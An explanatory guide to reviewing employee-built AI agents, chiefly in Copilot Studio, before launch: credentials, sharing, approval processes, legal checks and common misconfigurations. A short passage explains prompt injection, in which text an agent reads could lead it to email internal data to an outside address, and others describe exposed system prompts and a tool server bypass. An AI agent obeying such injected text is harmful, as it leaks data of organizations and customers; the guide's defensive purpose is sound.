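# What an organization's internal review should check before employee-built AI agents go live

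## Agents built by staff and the review before launch

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses steps and uses tools to carry out a task. A chatbot answers a question with text, but an agent can also look up an order, change a record or send a message, and it can take several such steps before it replies. Office workers with no programming background can now make agents themselves. An employee-built agent is one made by someone whose job is not software development, usually with a no-code or low-code tool. That person is the agent's builder, though some vendors use the term "maker" or "citizen developer". Organizations that allow employees to build agents must decide what to check before the builder's colleagues start using one.

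Employees can build an AI agent with little more than a description. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* says people can use Copilot Studio, a graphical tool, to create agents "without the need for data scientists or developers". In Microsoft's *Create a knowledge agent*, the builder types what the agent should do, and Copilot Studio drafts its instructions and suggests tools and material for it to read. UT Austin's guide to a lighter version of the tool, *Creating Agents with M365 Copilot (Copilot Studio Lite)*, describes a process that is about as simple. The builder enters a name, a description and instructions, adds files or websites, tries some questions in a test pane and clicks Create. At that point the agent is still private to its builder. *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026), a Microsoft product announcement, gives the example of an HR specialist who knows nothing about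 agent architectures and simply describes how the company takes on new employees.

### The help-desk agent and its parts

The example used throughout comes from a February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers about risky settings. A member of a support team makes a help-desk agent with simple instructions, connects it to a company database so that it can pull customer information from internal tables and give better answers, and shares it inside the company. This example also assumes that the agent is meant to send email, a detail added to Microsoft's version because later tests depend on it.

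A support worker might tell this agent that a customer complains of being charged twice. The agent looks up the customer and their payments, finds two charges on the same day, and writes a short explanation for the worker. If the worker asks, the agent then writes to the customer. Several parts have to work together to do this.

The builder writes the instructions in ordinary prose, stating what the agent is for and how it should respond. The language model reads them along with the user's request. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, a planning layer built on the model turns the request into an ordered list of steps, which the software then executes.

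An agent gets facts from knowledge sources, which are document stores, sites or databases that it may read. Copilot Studio treats these sources as read-only. Anything that changes a record or leaves the company, such as an email, goes through a tool. A tool may rely on a connector, a ready-made link through which an agent reads from or acts in another system. The help-desk agent also reaches its database through a tool, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside systems. Because tools can read as well as act, a list of an agent's knowledge sources may leave out some of the data it can see.

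A builder can also add a trigger, such as a time of day or a change in a database, that starts an agent without anyone present to ask it a question.

An agent that opens a customer database must sign in with someone's credentials, the proof of identity the database requires before it lets anyone read its data. Builders can set the agent to use the credentials of whoever is talking to it, so it can reach only what that person could already reach. They can also set it to use their own credentials, so it acts with the builder's access rights no matter who is using it. If a payroll manager builds an agent this way and shares it, a colleague with no access to salary records may be able to get them by asking the agent. Microsoft warns of this kind of oversharing, but builders can choose either setting unless an administrator removes one.

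Microsoft recommends the builder's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code, and the user's own credentials where only certain people may see the data. If administrators forbid builder's credentials, agents that run on a schedule fail because no user is there to sign in. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced a type of account that may ease this problem. It belongs to the agent itself and is for agents meant to outlast any one employee's time in a job. A reviewer of such an agent has to find out what its account can open, because neither the builder's rights nor the user's rights determine that.

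The builder also decides who can use the agent, known as its sharing scope. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* lists the options in Copilot Studio: named individuals, security groups (lists of accounts, such as everyone in the finance department) or the whole organization. Permission to chat with an agent is separate from permission to edit it. A co-author can change the agent, share it further and publish it, but not delete it. If an organization reviews an agent only once, while its sharing scope is narrow, a co-author may later change it substantially and publish it to many more people under the same name.

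Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It can happen because a language model takes in its instructions, the user's request and any text the agent has fetched as one stretch of language, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish its builder's instructions from those a stranger has typed into a document. Microsoft's researchers point out that if the model chooses an email's recipient and contents at run time, an attacker whose injected text succeeds could have the agent send internal data to an outside address. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent and doesn't need a password.

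### How an agent differs from a macro or an app

Employees have built their own software for decades, mostly in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet macro is a stored list of commands, and anyone who can read them can work out what the macro will do. A conventional app is longer and has more branches, but a programmer wrote each one. Builders of Copilot Studio's older chatbots similarly scripted each conversation, with fixed branches for the answers a user might give.

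An agent's model chooses the steps at run time, so reviewers can't read a complete list of them beforehand. Microsoft tells builders that the planner selects a tool largely by how well its name and description match the request. When someone asks for a translation, a tool called "TranslateText" is more likely to run than the same tool called "Flow1". Renaming a tool can therefore change what the agent does, whereas renaming a button label in a conventional app doesn't affect the program's logic. A reviewer who sees only that someone tidied up the labels might reasonably approve the change.

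The same input can also produce different runs. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, and a small early difference, such as which tool the agent calls first, affects everything after it. Runs also differ because the documents in a knowledge source change from week to week. Some agents can retain a user's preferences and patterns from earlier conversations, through a feature that Microsoft's *New and improved* describes as still in preview in 2026. Two colleagues could then type the same question into the same agent and set off different steps because of what each asked it last month.

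The builder also neither made nor controls the model an agent runs on. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as Copilot Studio's default model in October 2025. By late summer 2026 Microsoft had added Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 Chat to the models a builder can select. An agent that uses the default model may start to behave differently even though nobody in the organization has changed it. A new version of a spreadsheet program can break a macro too, but a broken macro tends to stop or produce an error, whereas an agent on a new model will probably keep running and answer a little differently.

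Builders are also giving agents longer tasks. The same 2026 update introduced a foundation for agents that adjust their path as they work instead of following a predefined one. Microsoft's example is an accounts-payable agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, gathers missing information and routes exceptions to a person for approval. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the number of possible runs grows quickly with the length of the task.

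Some steps can be scripted instead of left to the model. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, Microsoft advises a fixed script: "If something must happen exactly as specified, handle it deterministically." For medium-risk work, it suggests letting the agent act up to a set value or pausing the run until a manager approves. Most real agents will combine scripted steps with steps the model chooses, and a reviewer needs to know which are which. The reviewer can read the scripted steps, like a macro, but has to test the rest, and a test shows only what the agent did on that occasion. Copilot Studio helps somewhat by showing, during testing, which steps the planner chose and in what order.

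### Review, platform limits and monitoring

A pre-launch review is any check, by people or software, that an agent must pass before others can use it. It comes in three main forms. In an automatic scan, software compares the agent's settings with a list of rules, such as requiring every user to sign in. In a peer or manager check, a colleague or the builder's manager reads the instructions, looks at what the agent can access and perhaps tries it. In specialist approval, security, privacy or legal compliance staff review the agent. Scanning takes almost no effort per agent and can cover all of them. Specialists can ask what an agent is for and whether it needs the access it has, but there are few of them and their reviews take time.

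Microsoft reviews its employees' agents according to their reach, sorting them into personal agents that employees make for their own needs, agents that serve one part of the business, and agents for the whole company. Software does most of the review of personal agents, checking them against settings that administrators chose in advance. Agents with wider reach go through a security assessment, threat modeling (working out who might attack the system and how), a privacy assessment, and a review under the company's rules for responsible AI. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, and it doesn't include the number of faults the reviews found. Sorting by reach is sensible, but reach is an imperfect guide to risk, since an agent with three users can still delete a database table.

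Because the definition says "must", a warning that a builder can ignore doesn't count as a pre-launch review. Copilot Studio, for example, runs a security scan while the builder works and again at publication, and it warns a builder who has turned off sign-in or chosen to use the builder's credentials. Microsoft says the warning is meant to make sure the choice is deliberate, but the builder can still publish after reading it. The scan would be a pre-launch review if a bad result blocked publication until someone fixed the setting or approved an exception.

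Limits built into the platform are a separate kind of protection. Administrators can cap how widely builders share their agents, as Microsoft explains, or block particular connectors. They can also remove the option to use the builder's credentials, and Microsoft warns that this immediately affects every agent in the workspace, including those already in use. Limits work without anyone looking at individual agents, and they can shorten a review because nobody needs to check for a setting that builders cannot choose. The drawback is that a rule that stops a careless payroll agent also stops a harmless one that runs overnight.

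Monitoring begins after launch and includes reading conversation transcripts, watching for unusual actions and keeping a register of agents and their owners. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for this purpose. That figure covers agents of every kind, not only those that employees build. Monitoring can catch things that no earlier check could have, such as a change of model, but by then people are using the agent and some harm may already be done. Approval steps inside a run also count as monitoring, because a manager who approves one refund has not reviewed the agent that proposed it.

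Whether a pre-launch review detects faults and whether it reduces harm are separate questions. A review might find many faults but prevent little harm if the serious ones appear only after launch or if builders hide their agents from reviewers. It might also prevent harm while finding almost nothing, because builders who expect a check take more care. Scans of deployed agents, test runs, attack experiments and experiments on human reviewers provide evidence about detection. Incident reports, statistics on change approval in IT departments and surveys of staff who build without permission provide evidence about harm, most of them indirectly. Published rules show what organizations ask for, but not whether reviews detect faults or reduce harm.

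## What organizations require before approval

Microsoft publishes the rules its staff must follow before they share an agent, and the rules are detailed enough to apply to a particular case. Other organizations publish less about their own practice, and much of the remaining guidance comes from companies that sell agent-building tools.

### Microsoft's rules for its own staff

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, a guide that the company's IT department published in May 2026, presents the rules as a matrix. The review an agent needs depends on the tool its builder used, what the agent can do and how widely the builder wants to share it.

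Agents built with the two simplest tools can launch without review by the IT department, though it will take an agent down on request. One tool is SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents, and agents built there only answer questions about material stored in it. The other is Agent Builder, a light tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its agents can also read outside websites and internal sources from a preapproved list.

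Agents built in Copilot Studio can do more, so they face stricter rules. A builder can share one with up to ten people. To offer it to the whole company, the builder must get it into the company's agent catalog, which requires reviews of security, privacy, accessibility (whether people with disabilities can use it) and responsible AI, and another review that depends on the workspace and tools behind it. The responsible-AI program assesses the impact of internal projects against principles such as fairness, safety and transparency, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026).

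The help-desk agent reads a customer database and sends email, so it falls under the Copilot Studio rules. If the support team has nine members, the agent's builder can apparently publish it to all of them under the matrix without the catalog reviews. The ten-person limit restricts how many colleagues can use the agent, but not how many customers it can email. Other limits might stop the agent first, since Microsoft blocks certain actions in its employees' personal workspaces.

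Microsoft says it doesn't review read-only agents because its existing data controls already prevent overexposure. Staff and administrators label files and sites with one of four levels, from public to highly confidential, and software scans for sensitive material that lacks the right protection. An organization that copies the no-review rule without similar controls would lack this protection.

Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026), in *How Microsoft Does IT*, a conference presentation by three of the IT department's staff, described a finer way to sort agents. The department considers an agent's data, identity, security, legal compliance, responsible-AI issues and possible actions, then assigns it a color:

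- Green agents get automatic approval.
- Yellow agents go live while the review is still under way.
- Amber agents wait until reviewers approve them.
- Red agents need a high-risk exception.

One identity question is whether the agent acts with the user's access rights or the builder's. Changing that setting alone could therefore move an agent to another color. For yellow agents, the review comes too late to count as pre-launch.

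The matrix has changed little from an earlier version that Microsoft published, apart from the names of some tools, but the systems around it have changed more. Since late spring, Agent Builder users have been able to submit agents to the company catalog, a route that the matrix doesn't list for that tool. By August, RCPmag reported, Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of agents, too many to review by hand, and its administrators were using automated rules to pick out agents by their permissions, connectors and usage. Microsoft acknowledged that this approach was unfinished. In November it released a preview of a continuously updated view of agent risk. The matrix is still the latest full statement of which agents need review, but administrators increasingly use software to decide which ones to look at first.

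Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* offers a simpler scheme for customers, which divides agent building into three zones. In the first, anyone can build agents, but the agents are read-only and private. In the second, trained employees build agents for other teams, with help from a coach and a review process that the IT department manages. In the third, professional developers build the large or potentially risky agents. The help-desk agent belongs in the second zone because it can send email and serves a whole team. Administrators enforce the zones with separate workspaces, each with its own limits on who can build and which connectors they can use.

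### How a submission reaches an administrator

Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* (2026) and Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026), a walk-through by a systems engineer, describe the same main steps for moving an agent from Agent Builder to the company catalog. The builder opens the agent for editing, selects "Submit to your org catalog" and fills in the required information. The request then joins a queue in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where administrators manage the organization's accounts and software.

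Administrators receive no notification of new requests, according to Topedia, so the organization needs its own way to alert them, such as a ticket in its service-desk system. Microsoft's overview page shows the number of pending requests but lists only the three newest, so older ones are easy to miss when many come in.

According to Microsoft's *Configure Agent Publishing and Deployment Controls*, only people with one of two senior administrator roles can approve a request to publish an agent. They examine the agent's description, data sources, custom actions and the permissions it requests, including any that let it act without a user present. An administrator who publishes the agent chooses who can use it, may apply a template of security rules, and accepts the permissions on the organization's behalf.

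That list doesn't include test runs, so an administrator could approve the help-desk agent without asking it any questions. The description contains only what the agent's builder chose to write.

After approval, the system makes a copy of the agent for colleagues to install and leaves the builder's original in place. Changes to the original don't reach colleagues until the builder submits the new version and an administrator approves it, so a co-author can't quietly rewrite an approved agent. The documents the agent reads and the model it runs on can still change, and the builder may still be able to share the unreviewed original by link.

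For Copilot Studio agents, administrators have to switch on approval of new agents and approval of updates separately. Microsoft warns that agents can reach users with no administrative oversight if approval of new agents is off. If approval of updates is off, an agent that passed review could later gain capabilities that nobody checked.

### Enforcement after launch

Organizations can also let builders launch agents first and deal later with any that break the rules. Microsoft's *Define and enforce agent compliance with Copilot Studio Kit Compliance Hub* describes a tool for this in an add-on kit for administrators, who set a risk threshold, a deadline for repairs and a penalty for missing it. Builders can then create agents freely within the platform's limits.

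When an agent crosses the threshold, the Compliance Hub opens a case and notifies the builder, who must give a business reason for the agent, confirm who owns it and fix the problem. If the builder misses the deadline, the hub applies the penalty that administrators chose. Under quarantine, nobody can use the agent, but its owner can still repair it. Deletion is permanent. The mildest option only refers the agent to an administrator for review, and the agent can stay in use until that review happens.

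If the help-desk agent crosses the threshold because its builder turned off sign-in, and the deadline is seven days, colleagues could keep using it without sign-in for a week. That may be tolerable for an agent that answers questions about the cafeteria, but a week is long enough for customer data to leak. The hub works best as a second check, because it can catch agents that became risky after an earlier one.

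### Rules outside Microsoft

ServiceNow, which sells software for handling workplace requests and IT operations, puts more weight on testing. ServiceNow's *Governance for agentic development* covers apps and agents that its Build Agent tool generates from a written description. It tells customers to have a person review the result before launch if any one of these conditions holds:

- It uses personal, regulated or otherwise sensitive data.
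- It contains scripts or business rules, or connects to outside systems.
- It creates or changes access rights.
- Nobody has tested it with the organization's own data and configuration.

ServiceNow's seven-item checklist requires an approved idea, access controls, reviewed code, passed tests, a validated release process, documentation and updated audit logs. Build Agent can automatically change whatever failed until the test passes, so a pass shows that the app meets the test, but no person may have looked at why it failed at first. ServiceNow also restricts Build Agent to administrators, so its rules are written for more technical builders than Microsoft's are.

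Software from Reltio, a data-management vendor, scans an agent's instructions for security problems. A human approver then reads the results alongside the agent's configuration before accepting or rejecting the agent.

Miro, whose main product is an online whiteboard, describes a five-stage process for its own agents in *The new governance and compliance framework for AI agents and automation*. An employee must first explain what business problem the agent would solve and whether Miro already has a tool for it. Security and privacy staff then score the risk by the kind of data involved and say what protections the agent needs. Specialists design and build it, test it against the agreed design, and check that the protections work. Finally, the employee who asked for the agent tries it out.

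That employee also formally accepts any remaining risk. Miro presumably wants the people who benefit from an agent to answer for it, but those people also have the strongest reason to call the remaining risk acceptable. At Miro, employees request agents and engineers build them, so the process avoids much of the problem that employee-built agents pose.

Governments have their own concerns about public records and accountability. *Copilot Studio Governance for Public Sector* (Wallace and McLendon, 2026), written by two Microsoft employees, offers them a table that divides approval among several people. The table is advice to public bodies, not a government rule.

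| Decision | Who approves it | Risk | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a SharePoint site as a knowledge source | The site's owner, guided by the data's classification | Medium | The site is on a register of approved sources |
| Register a tool that acts as the signed-in user | IT administrator | High | IT approves the connection in advance |
| Publish the agent to a channel, such as Teams or a website | Head of the business area | Medium | The channel suits the sensitivity of the data |
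| Choose the co-owners | The builder, who records the choice centrally | Low | One named person is always accountable |
| Change a published agent | A co-owner | Medium | The change goes in a log |

The scheme gives each decision to someone likely to know the answer. For example, a site's owner can tell whether a folder holds personnel files, when an IT administrator may not know. But the table assigns nobody to judge the agent as a whole, and parts that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. The help-desk agent's database and email tool might each pass review, yet together expose customer records to theft by prompt injection. The table also has no row for an agent that uses its builder's credentials, although builders are asked elsewhere in the scheme to state how each tool signs in.

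### The World Economic Forum's authorization model

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, offers the most complete published model. It proposes a written record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The record states what an agent can do and what the organization allows it to do in one workflow. If two departments use the same agent for different work, each use needs its own record.

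An ACAP has seven sections. The first two cover the agent's purpose and limits, and the people, systems and data around it. The third sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also lists "consequential events", meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security or similar effect, with a checkpoint and an approver for each. The last four cover technical controls, test evidence, monitoring with a log of changes, and sign-offs with renewal dates.

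For the help-desk agent, looking up a payment might be permitted, emailing a customer might be conditional on a worker's approval, and issuing a refund might be prohibited. The fourth section would have to describe what prevents the agent from issuing a refund. An instruction not to issue refunds would be weak evidence, but a database account without permission to change payments would be strong evidence.

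The record must pass two reviews before launch. At the first, the person responsible for the agent and a separate person responsible for its risk must approve the design and agree on what evidence they will want to see. At the second, the controls must work in the live system, the test results must meet the agreed thresholds, and monitoring must be running. Staff must also have tested pausing the agent and revoking its access. After launch, any expansion of the agent's authority needs new evidence and new signatures.

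The Forum expects many agents to start outside this process. An employee's experiment should enter it when the agent begins to interact with company systems, operate across teams or cause consequential events. This trigger is more useful than a headcount because it would catch the help-desk agent on its first day. But completing the record would take considerable work, and an office worker who made an agent in an afternoon would need help from engineers, risk staff and subject experts. The Forum does let organizations match the level of detail to the risk. It based the model on workshops, interviews and working-group meetings, and calls it an early contribution that will need revision.

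### A common checklist

Despite their differences, these documents keep returning to the same seven subjects.

| Item | What the builder should be able to answer | Examples of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who is responsible for the agent, and who takes over if they leave? | Microsoft's general policy asks for two owners, one of them a full-time employee |
| Purpose | What is the agent for, and does another tool already do it? | Miro asks both questions first; the World Economic Forum also wants a list of tasks the agent must not do |
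| Data | Which files and records can it read, and who agreed to that? | Wallace and McLendon want specific folders instead of whole sites, and the data owner's consent for restricted material |
| Permissions | What can it change or send, and with whose access rights? | Microsoft's administrators review these before publication |
| Tests | What did someone try, and what happened? | ServiceNow requires passed tests; the World Economic Forum also wants repeatable results |
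| Rollback | Who can stop the agent or restore an earlier version, and how? | The World Economic Forum wants staff to test this before launch |
| Retirement | What ends the agent's access when nobody needs it? | Microsoft deletes some agents when their owners leave; ServiceNow flags those idle for over 90 days that still hold permissions |

Organizations focus most consistently on ownership and permissions, perhaps because software can record them easily. Scans can also check for faulty settings, such as the ten misconfigurations that Microsoft's security researchers described in February. The rules for simple agents give less attention to tests and rollback. Microsoft includes version control and rollback in a checklist for administrators, but as part of planning for the whole platform, which doesn't show whether anyone can restore a particular agent.

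### Questions the law adds

An agent that passes that checklist may still need a legal assessment. Since May 2018, Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required organizations to carry out a data-protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the organization describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them.

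The regulation's examples include large-scale use of health data, and systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The help-desk agent may not meet that test if it only explains charges to a support worker, but an agent that scored customers to decide who gets credit probably would.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is used for, whichever tool it was built with. Its high-risk uses include filtering job applications, evaluating workers' performance and assessing people's creditworthiness. A recruiter who builds an agent to rank applicants could therefore bring the organization under these rules, even if colleagues use the same tool for translation. The organization might also count as the system's provider, and providers have heavier duties than organizations that use a system someone else supplied. The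 Act has exceptions for some narrow tasks, but they don't cover systems that profile people.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and include a ban on inferring employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for this group of uses to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Legal staff should confirm which date is in force before a builder relies on either.

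Employment rules can add another step. In Europe, works councils represent staff in dealings with their employer. Microsoft had to take its Employee Self-Service Agent, which answers HR and IT questions, to these councils for additional review because it could access sensitive personal information. A builder can't be expected to know all this law, but an intake form can ask whether the agent uses personal data and whether it ranks, evaluates or monitors people. If either answer is yes, someone with legal training should review the agent.

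### Three ways to organize a review

An organization can approve every agent centrally, review agents according to risk, or rely on platform limits with little review. The organizations that publish rules offer little evidence about which works best. Microsoft tracks how many professionally built agents comply with its policies and how long the others take to fix, but its guide includes no figures for either. Microsoft says these agents tend to fall out of compliance when it introduces new policies or deadlines. Miro reports better consistency and security after six months, also without figures. Neither company says how many agents its reviewers rejected.

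Central approval makes most sense when an organization has few agents and little experience with them. One team applies the same standard to everyone and doesn't have to trust a builder's opinion that an agent is harmless. It notices when two departments are building the same thing, and it learns from each mistake. It can also see risks that no single builder could, such as many agents depending on one connector with a security flaw.

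The number of agents makes it hard to review each one. If a specialist spends an hour on each, a thousand submissions take about half a working year. Powers and colleagues counted more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents at Microsoft, where the team of AI administrators began with five people working part-time. At that ratio, approval would either take months or become a formality. IT departments have long used central approval for ordinary software changes, and their results are a better guide to its value than the published rules.

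Platform limits avoid the wait for review and don't depend on a reviewer noticing a risky setting. An agent that has read-only access and the same permissions as the person using it can't delete records or open files that the person couldn't already open. For a large organization whose staff mostly want to search documents, these limits may remove more risk than interviewing builders would.

Technical limits don't ensure, however, that an agent should exist or that its answers are right. An HR agent can give wrong answers from an outdated leave policy without breaking any technical rule. Limits also depend on administrators keeping up with changes to the platform. Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026) warned in October that from November 4 Microsoft would by default let every ordinary user create agent identity blueprints, which had previously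 required a special role. These templates hold the credentials and permissions for a whole family of agents. Administrators could switch the setting off, but that wouldn't remove blueprints users had already made.

Review by risk tier tries to keep the advantages of both. Software reviews the many simple agents, and specialists review the few that could do serious damage. A builder with a harmless idea gets an answer at once and so has less reason to avoid the process. This is the most plausible design for an organization with more agents than its staff can review, and Microsoft, Wallace and McLendon, and the World Economic Forum all recommend some version of it.

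Tiered review depends on putting each agent in the right tier. A support worker filling in a form may not know that the agent uses their own credentials, or may not realize that an email tool can send data outside the company. The platform already records which credentials and tools an agent uses, so organizations should set the tier from the agent's actual settings wherever they can and ask the builder only about purpose and legal use. They should reassess the tier whenever someone adds a tool or shares the agent more widely.

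## Faults that show in an agent's settings

A reviewer can find many of an agent's faults in its settings, which show who can use it, what it can reach and whose access rights it acts with. The February post that introduced the help-desk agent lists ten such faults that Microsoft's security researchers had seen in deployed agents, with ready-made searches for finding them across an organization. In the researchers' story, the support worker also turns off sign-in for the agent because it is "only" shared internally. The researchers say the resulting agent has more than half of the ten faults, but they don't say which.

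### Access

The sharing page lists who can use the agent. Builders often share an agent with the whole company because it is quick, but colleagues who don't know what the agent is for may then trigger actions by accident. An intruder who has taken over any employee's account can use the agent too. If the help-desk agent is open to everyone, the reviewer should have the builder share it with only the support team's security group.

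The authentication setting determines whether people must sign in. When it is off, anyone with the link can use the agent, including people outside the company. Builders turn sign-in off for a test and forget about it, or assume it is optional. The help-desk builder's reasoning fails here because an agent without sign-in can't distinguish an employee from a stranger. Keeping the link unpublicized offers little protection. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* describes finding tens of thousands of Copilot Studio agents from outside the organizations that owned them, although that count includes agents that not everyone could use. Copilot Studio now requires sign-in by default.

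The third access fault is that the agent uses its builder's credentials. Suppose Dana, a senior support worker, built the help-desk agent. She is allowed to read customers' payments and fraud investigation notes, but Sam, a new colleague, is allowed to read only the payments. Sam asks the agent why a customer's account is frozen.

| Credentials setting | Account that opens the database | What Sam gets |
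|---|---|---|
| User's credentials | Sam's | The payments, but not the fraud notes |
| Builder's credentials | Dana's | The payments and the fraud notes |

In the second case, the database works correctly because Dana is allowed to read the notes. Its log will probably show Dana as the reader, which could mislead anyone who investigates later. If Dana can also change records, Sam may be able to change them through the agent.

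Each tool has its own credentials setting, so the reviewer has to open the tools one by one. Microsoft says in one post that Copilot Studio's tools use the user's credentials by default, but that certain tools default to the builder's.

Turning off sign-in makes this fault more likely. Without sign-in, an agent can't identify its user or act with that person's rights, so its database tool must rely on the builder's credentials, some other stored password or no credentials at all. A reviewer who finds sign-in turned off and a working database tool should look for the second fault straight away. For the help-desk agent, the fix is to turn sign-in on and set the database tool to use each worker's credentials.

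### Outward channels

An agent that can send email can send data out of the company. Microsoft's searches look for agents whose model fills in the email's details while the agent is running, and for agents that send email to outside addresses. The usual fix is to allow only fixed recipients or approved domains (the part of an address after the @ sign).

That advice doesn't suit the help-desk agent, whose customers could use any email provider. A reviewer could instead require a scripted step that takes the address from the customer's record, so the model never chooses it. A support worker should also approve each message, because an email to the right customer could still contain someone else's payment details.

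Builders can also have an agent send data out through a raw web request, which goes directly to a web address instead of through a connector. Connectors check who is calling, validate what the agent sends and limit how often it can call. A direct request often bypasses these controls. Builders tend to add one while testing, perhaps by copying an example, and then leave it in place.

The reviewer should check whether the address belongs to a service that already has a connector, whether the connection is encrypted, and whether it uses a nonstandard port (a port is a numbered entry point on a server). The help-desk agent has no such request. If its builder added one to look up parcel deliveries, the reviewer should ask for an official connector or get the IT department to approve that exact address.

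### Passwords and tool servers

Builders sometimes paste a password or an API key, which is a password for programs, into an agent's instructions or steps. Anyone who can open the agent's definition can then read it, and users may be able to get it too. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month measurement of the top 10,000 custom GPTs, which are assistants that people build inside ChatGPT. Nearly 90% of their system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives, were exposed.

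Employees paste keys into agents partly because they lack training. Itamar Apelblat, who runs the security company Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that pasting a key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. He says most business users understand passwords and keys but not OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without holding their password.

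In the help-desk agent, the reviewer would look for a database password in the instructions and in the tool's settings. If there is one, the fix is to move it to a secure store, from which the agent retrieves it when it runs. Someone should also replace the old password, because a colleague may already have copied it.

The reviewer should look closely at any tools an agent gets through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The help-desk agent reaches its database through one. Microsoft warns that such tools may be on by default, carry over when someone copies an agent, or stay active after they are no longer needed. The reviewer should have the builder remove any tool the agent doesn't need, but this doesn't ensure that the data behind the remaining tools is safe.

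Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, found a gap in the tool limits of a demonstration system he had built. Three agents, for sales, finance and inventory, shared one server with eight tools. Each agent could use only the tools on its own list, so the finance agent couldn't call the inventory tool even if an attacker persuaded it to try. But the server didn't check who was calling, so while it was online, anyone with its address could bypass the agents and use all eight tools. Gomez suggests asking of any such limit, "who enforces this when the caller is not the agent?"

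For the help-desk agent, the reviewer should therefore ask whether the server rejects unknown callers and which account it uses to open the database. If the builder doesn't know, whoever runs the server has to answer. The reviewer should also check how much each tool can do. A tool that looks up one customer's payments is easy to limit, but Gomez points out that the agent's settings can't restrict a general tool for reading records to particular tables, so those limits have to be set on the server.

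Weak credentials are common on MCP servers. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. In a survey described in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, about 14% of organizations set no restriction on which servers their agents could use. Among those with an approved list, fewer than half had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it.

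### Upkeep

The other three faults are missing instructions, unused parts and departed owners. An agent without instructions has little to keep it to its purpose, so users can more easily steer it, and it may call tools in ways its builder never planned. Microsoft's search finds only agents with no instructions, so the help-desk agent, which has simple ones, would pass even if they never say which customers' records a worker may ask about. A person has to read the instructions and have the builder add any missing limits.

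Unused agents and connections are a risk because they still work. A forgotten agent can answer anyone who finds it, and a forgotten tool may still hold its builder's credentials. Microsoft's searches find published agents unused for 30 days and drafts unchanged for 30 days. An administrator can quarantine such an agent and delete it later if nobody objects.

An agent may also keep running after its owner has left, with nobody responsible for correcting it. The search for these agents checks for disabled owner accounts, so it would miss a builder who moved from support to marketing and still has an active account. A new agent has a current owner, so at launch the reviewer can only guard against this problem by requiring a second owner.

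At launch, the help-desk agent probably has five of the ten faults: broad sharing, no sign-in, the builder's credentials, an email tool that lets the model choose the recipient, and a tool server nobody has reviewed. It would have a sixth if it also contained a pasted password.

### What software can check at publication

Copilot Studio's automatic scan covers three of the ten faults. Microsoft says it warns builders about sign-in, the use of the builder's credentials, and sharing the agent with everyone in the organization. Microsoft's searches cover all ten, but they are meant for security staff and are not part of the publication process.

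| Fault | Warning at publication | What software can find | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sharing | Yes | Who can use the agent | Whether they all need it |
| No sign-in | Yes | The setting | Whether the agent is meant for the public |
| Builder's credentials | Yes | Which tools use them | Whether every user may see what the builder sees |
| Risky email | No | Outside addresses, or details the model fills in | Whom the agent needs to write to |
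| Raw web requests | No | The address, port and encryption | Whether a connector would do |
| Pasted passwords | No | Text that looks like a key | What the key opens |
| Tool servers | No | Which ones the agent uses | Whether it needs them |
| Missing instructions | No | An empty field | Whether the instructions fit the job |
| Unused parts | No | The date of last use | Whether the agent is seasonal, such as one for annual budgets |
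| Departed owner | No | A disabled account | Who should take over |

Administrators can turn some of these warnings into blocks. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*, a June 2026 post, describes a preview setting that requires every agent in a workspace to use Microsoft's own sign-in. Noncompliant agents already in use stop responding until someone fixes them. The post recommends counting those agents before turning on the setting, using an inventory that lists how users sign in to each one.

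The option to forbid builder's credentials was due for general release on August 25, 2026, and would be off by default, according to a Microsoft notice on itelio's website. Microsoft also planned a more selective control, with a preview in July and general release in September, that stops builders from sharing an agent that relies on unsafe credentials, such as their own. This control suits the help-desk case better than a total ban because Dana could keep a private agent that uses Dana's own rights but couldn't share it with Sam.

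No setting shows whether a knowledge source suits the people who will use the agent. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* gives the example of someone who uploads salary data to a chatbot. Everyone who can use the chatbot can then ask about salaries, because the original file's permissions don't apply to the uploaded copy. Software can report that an agent holds a spreadsheet and that 400 people can use the agent, and it may be able to flag a confidentiality label if the file has one. But someone who knows the business has to recognize that an unlabeled file called "Q3 planning" lists the people about to be laid off.

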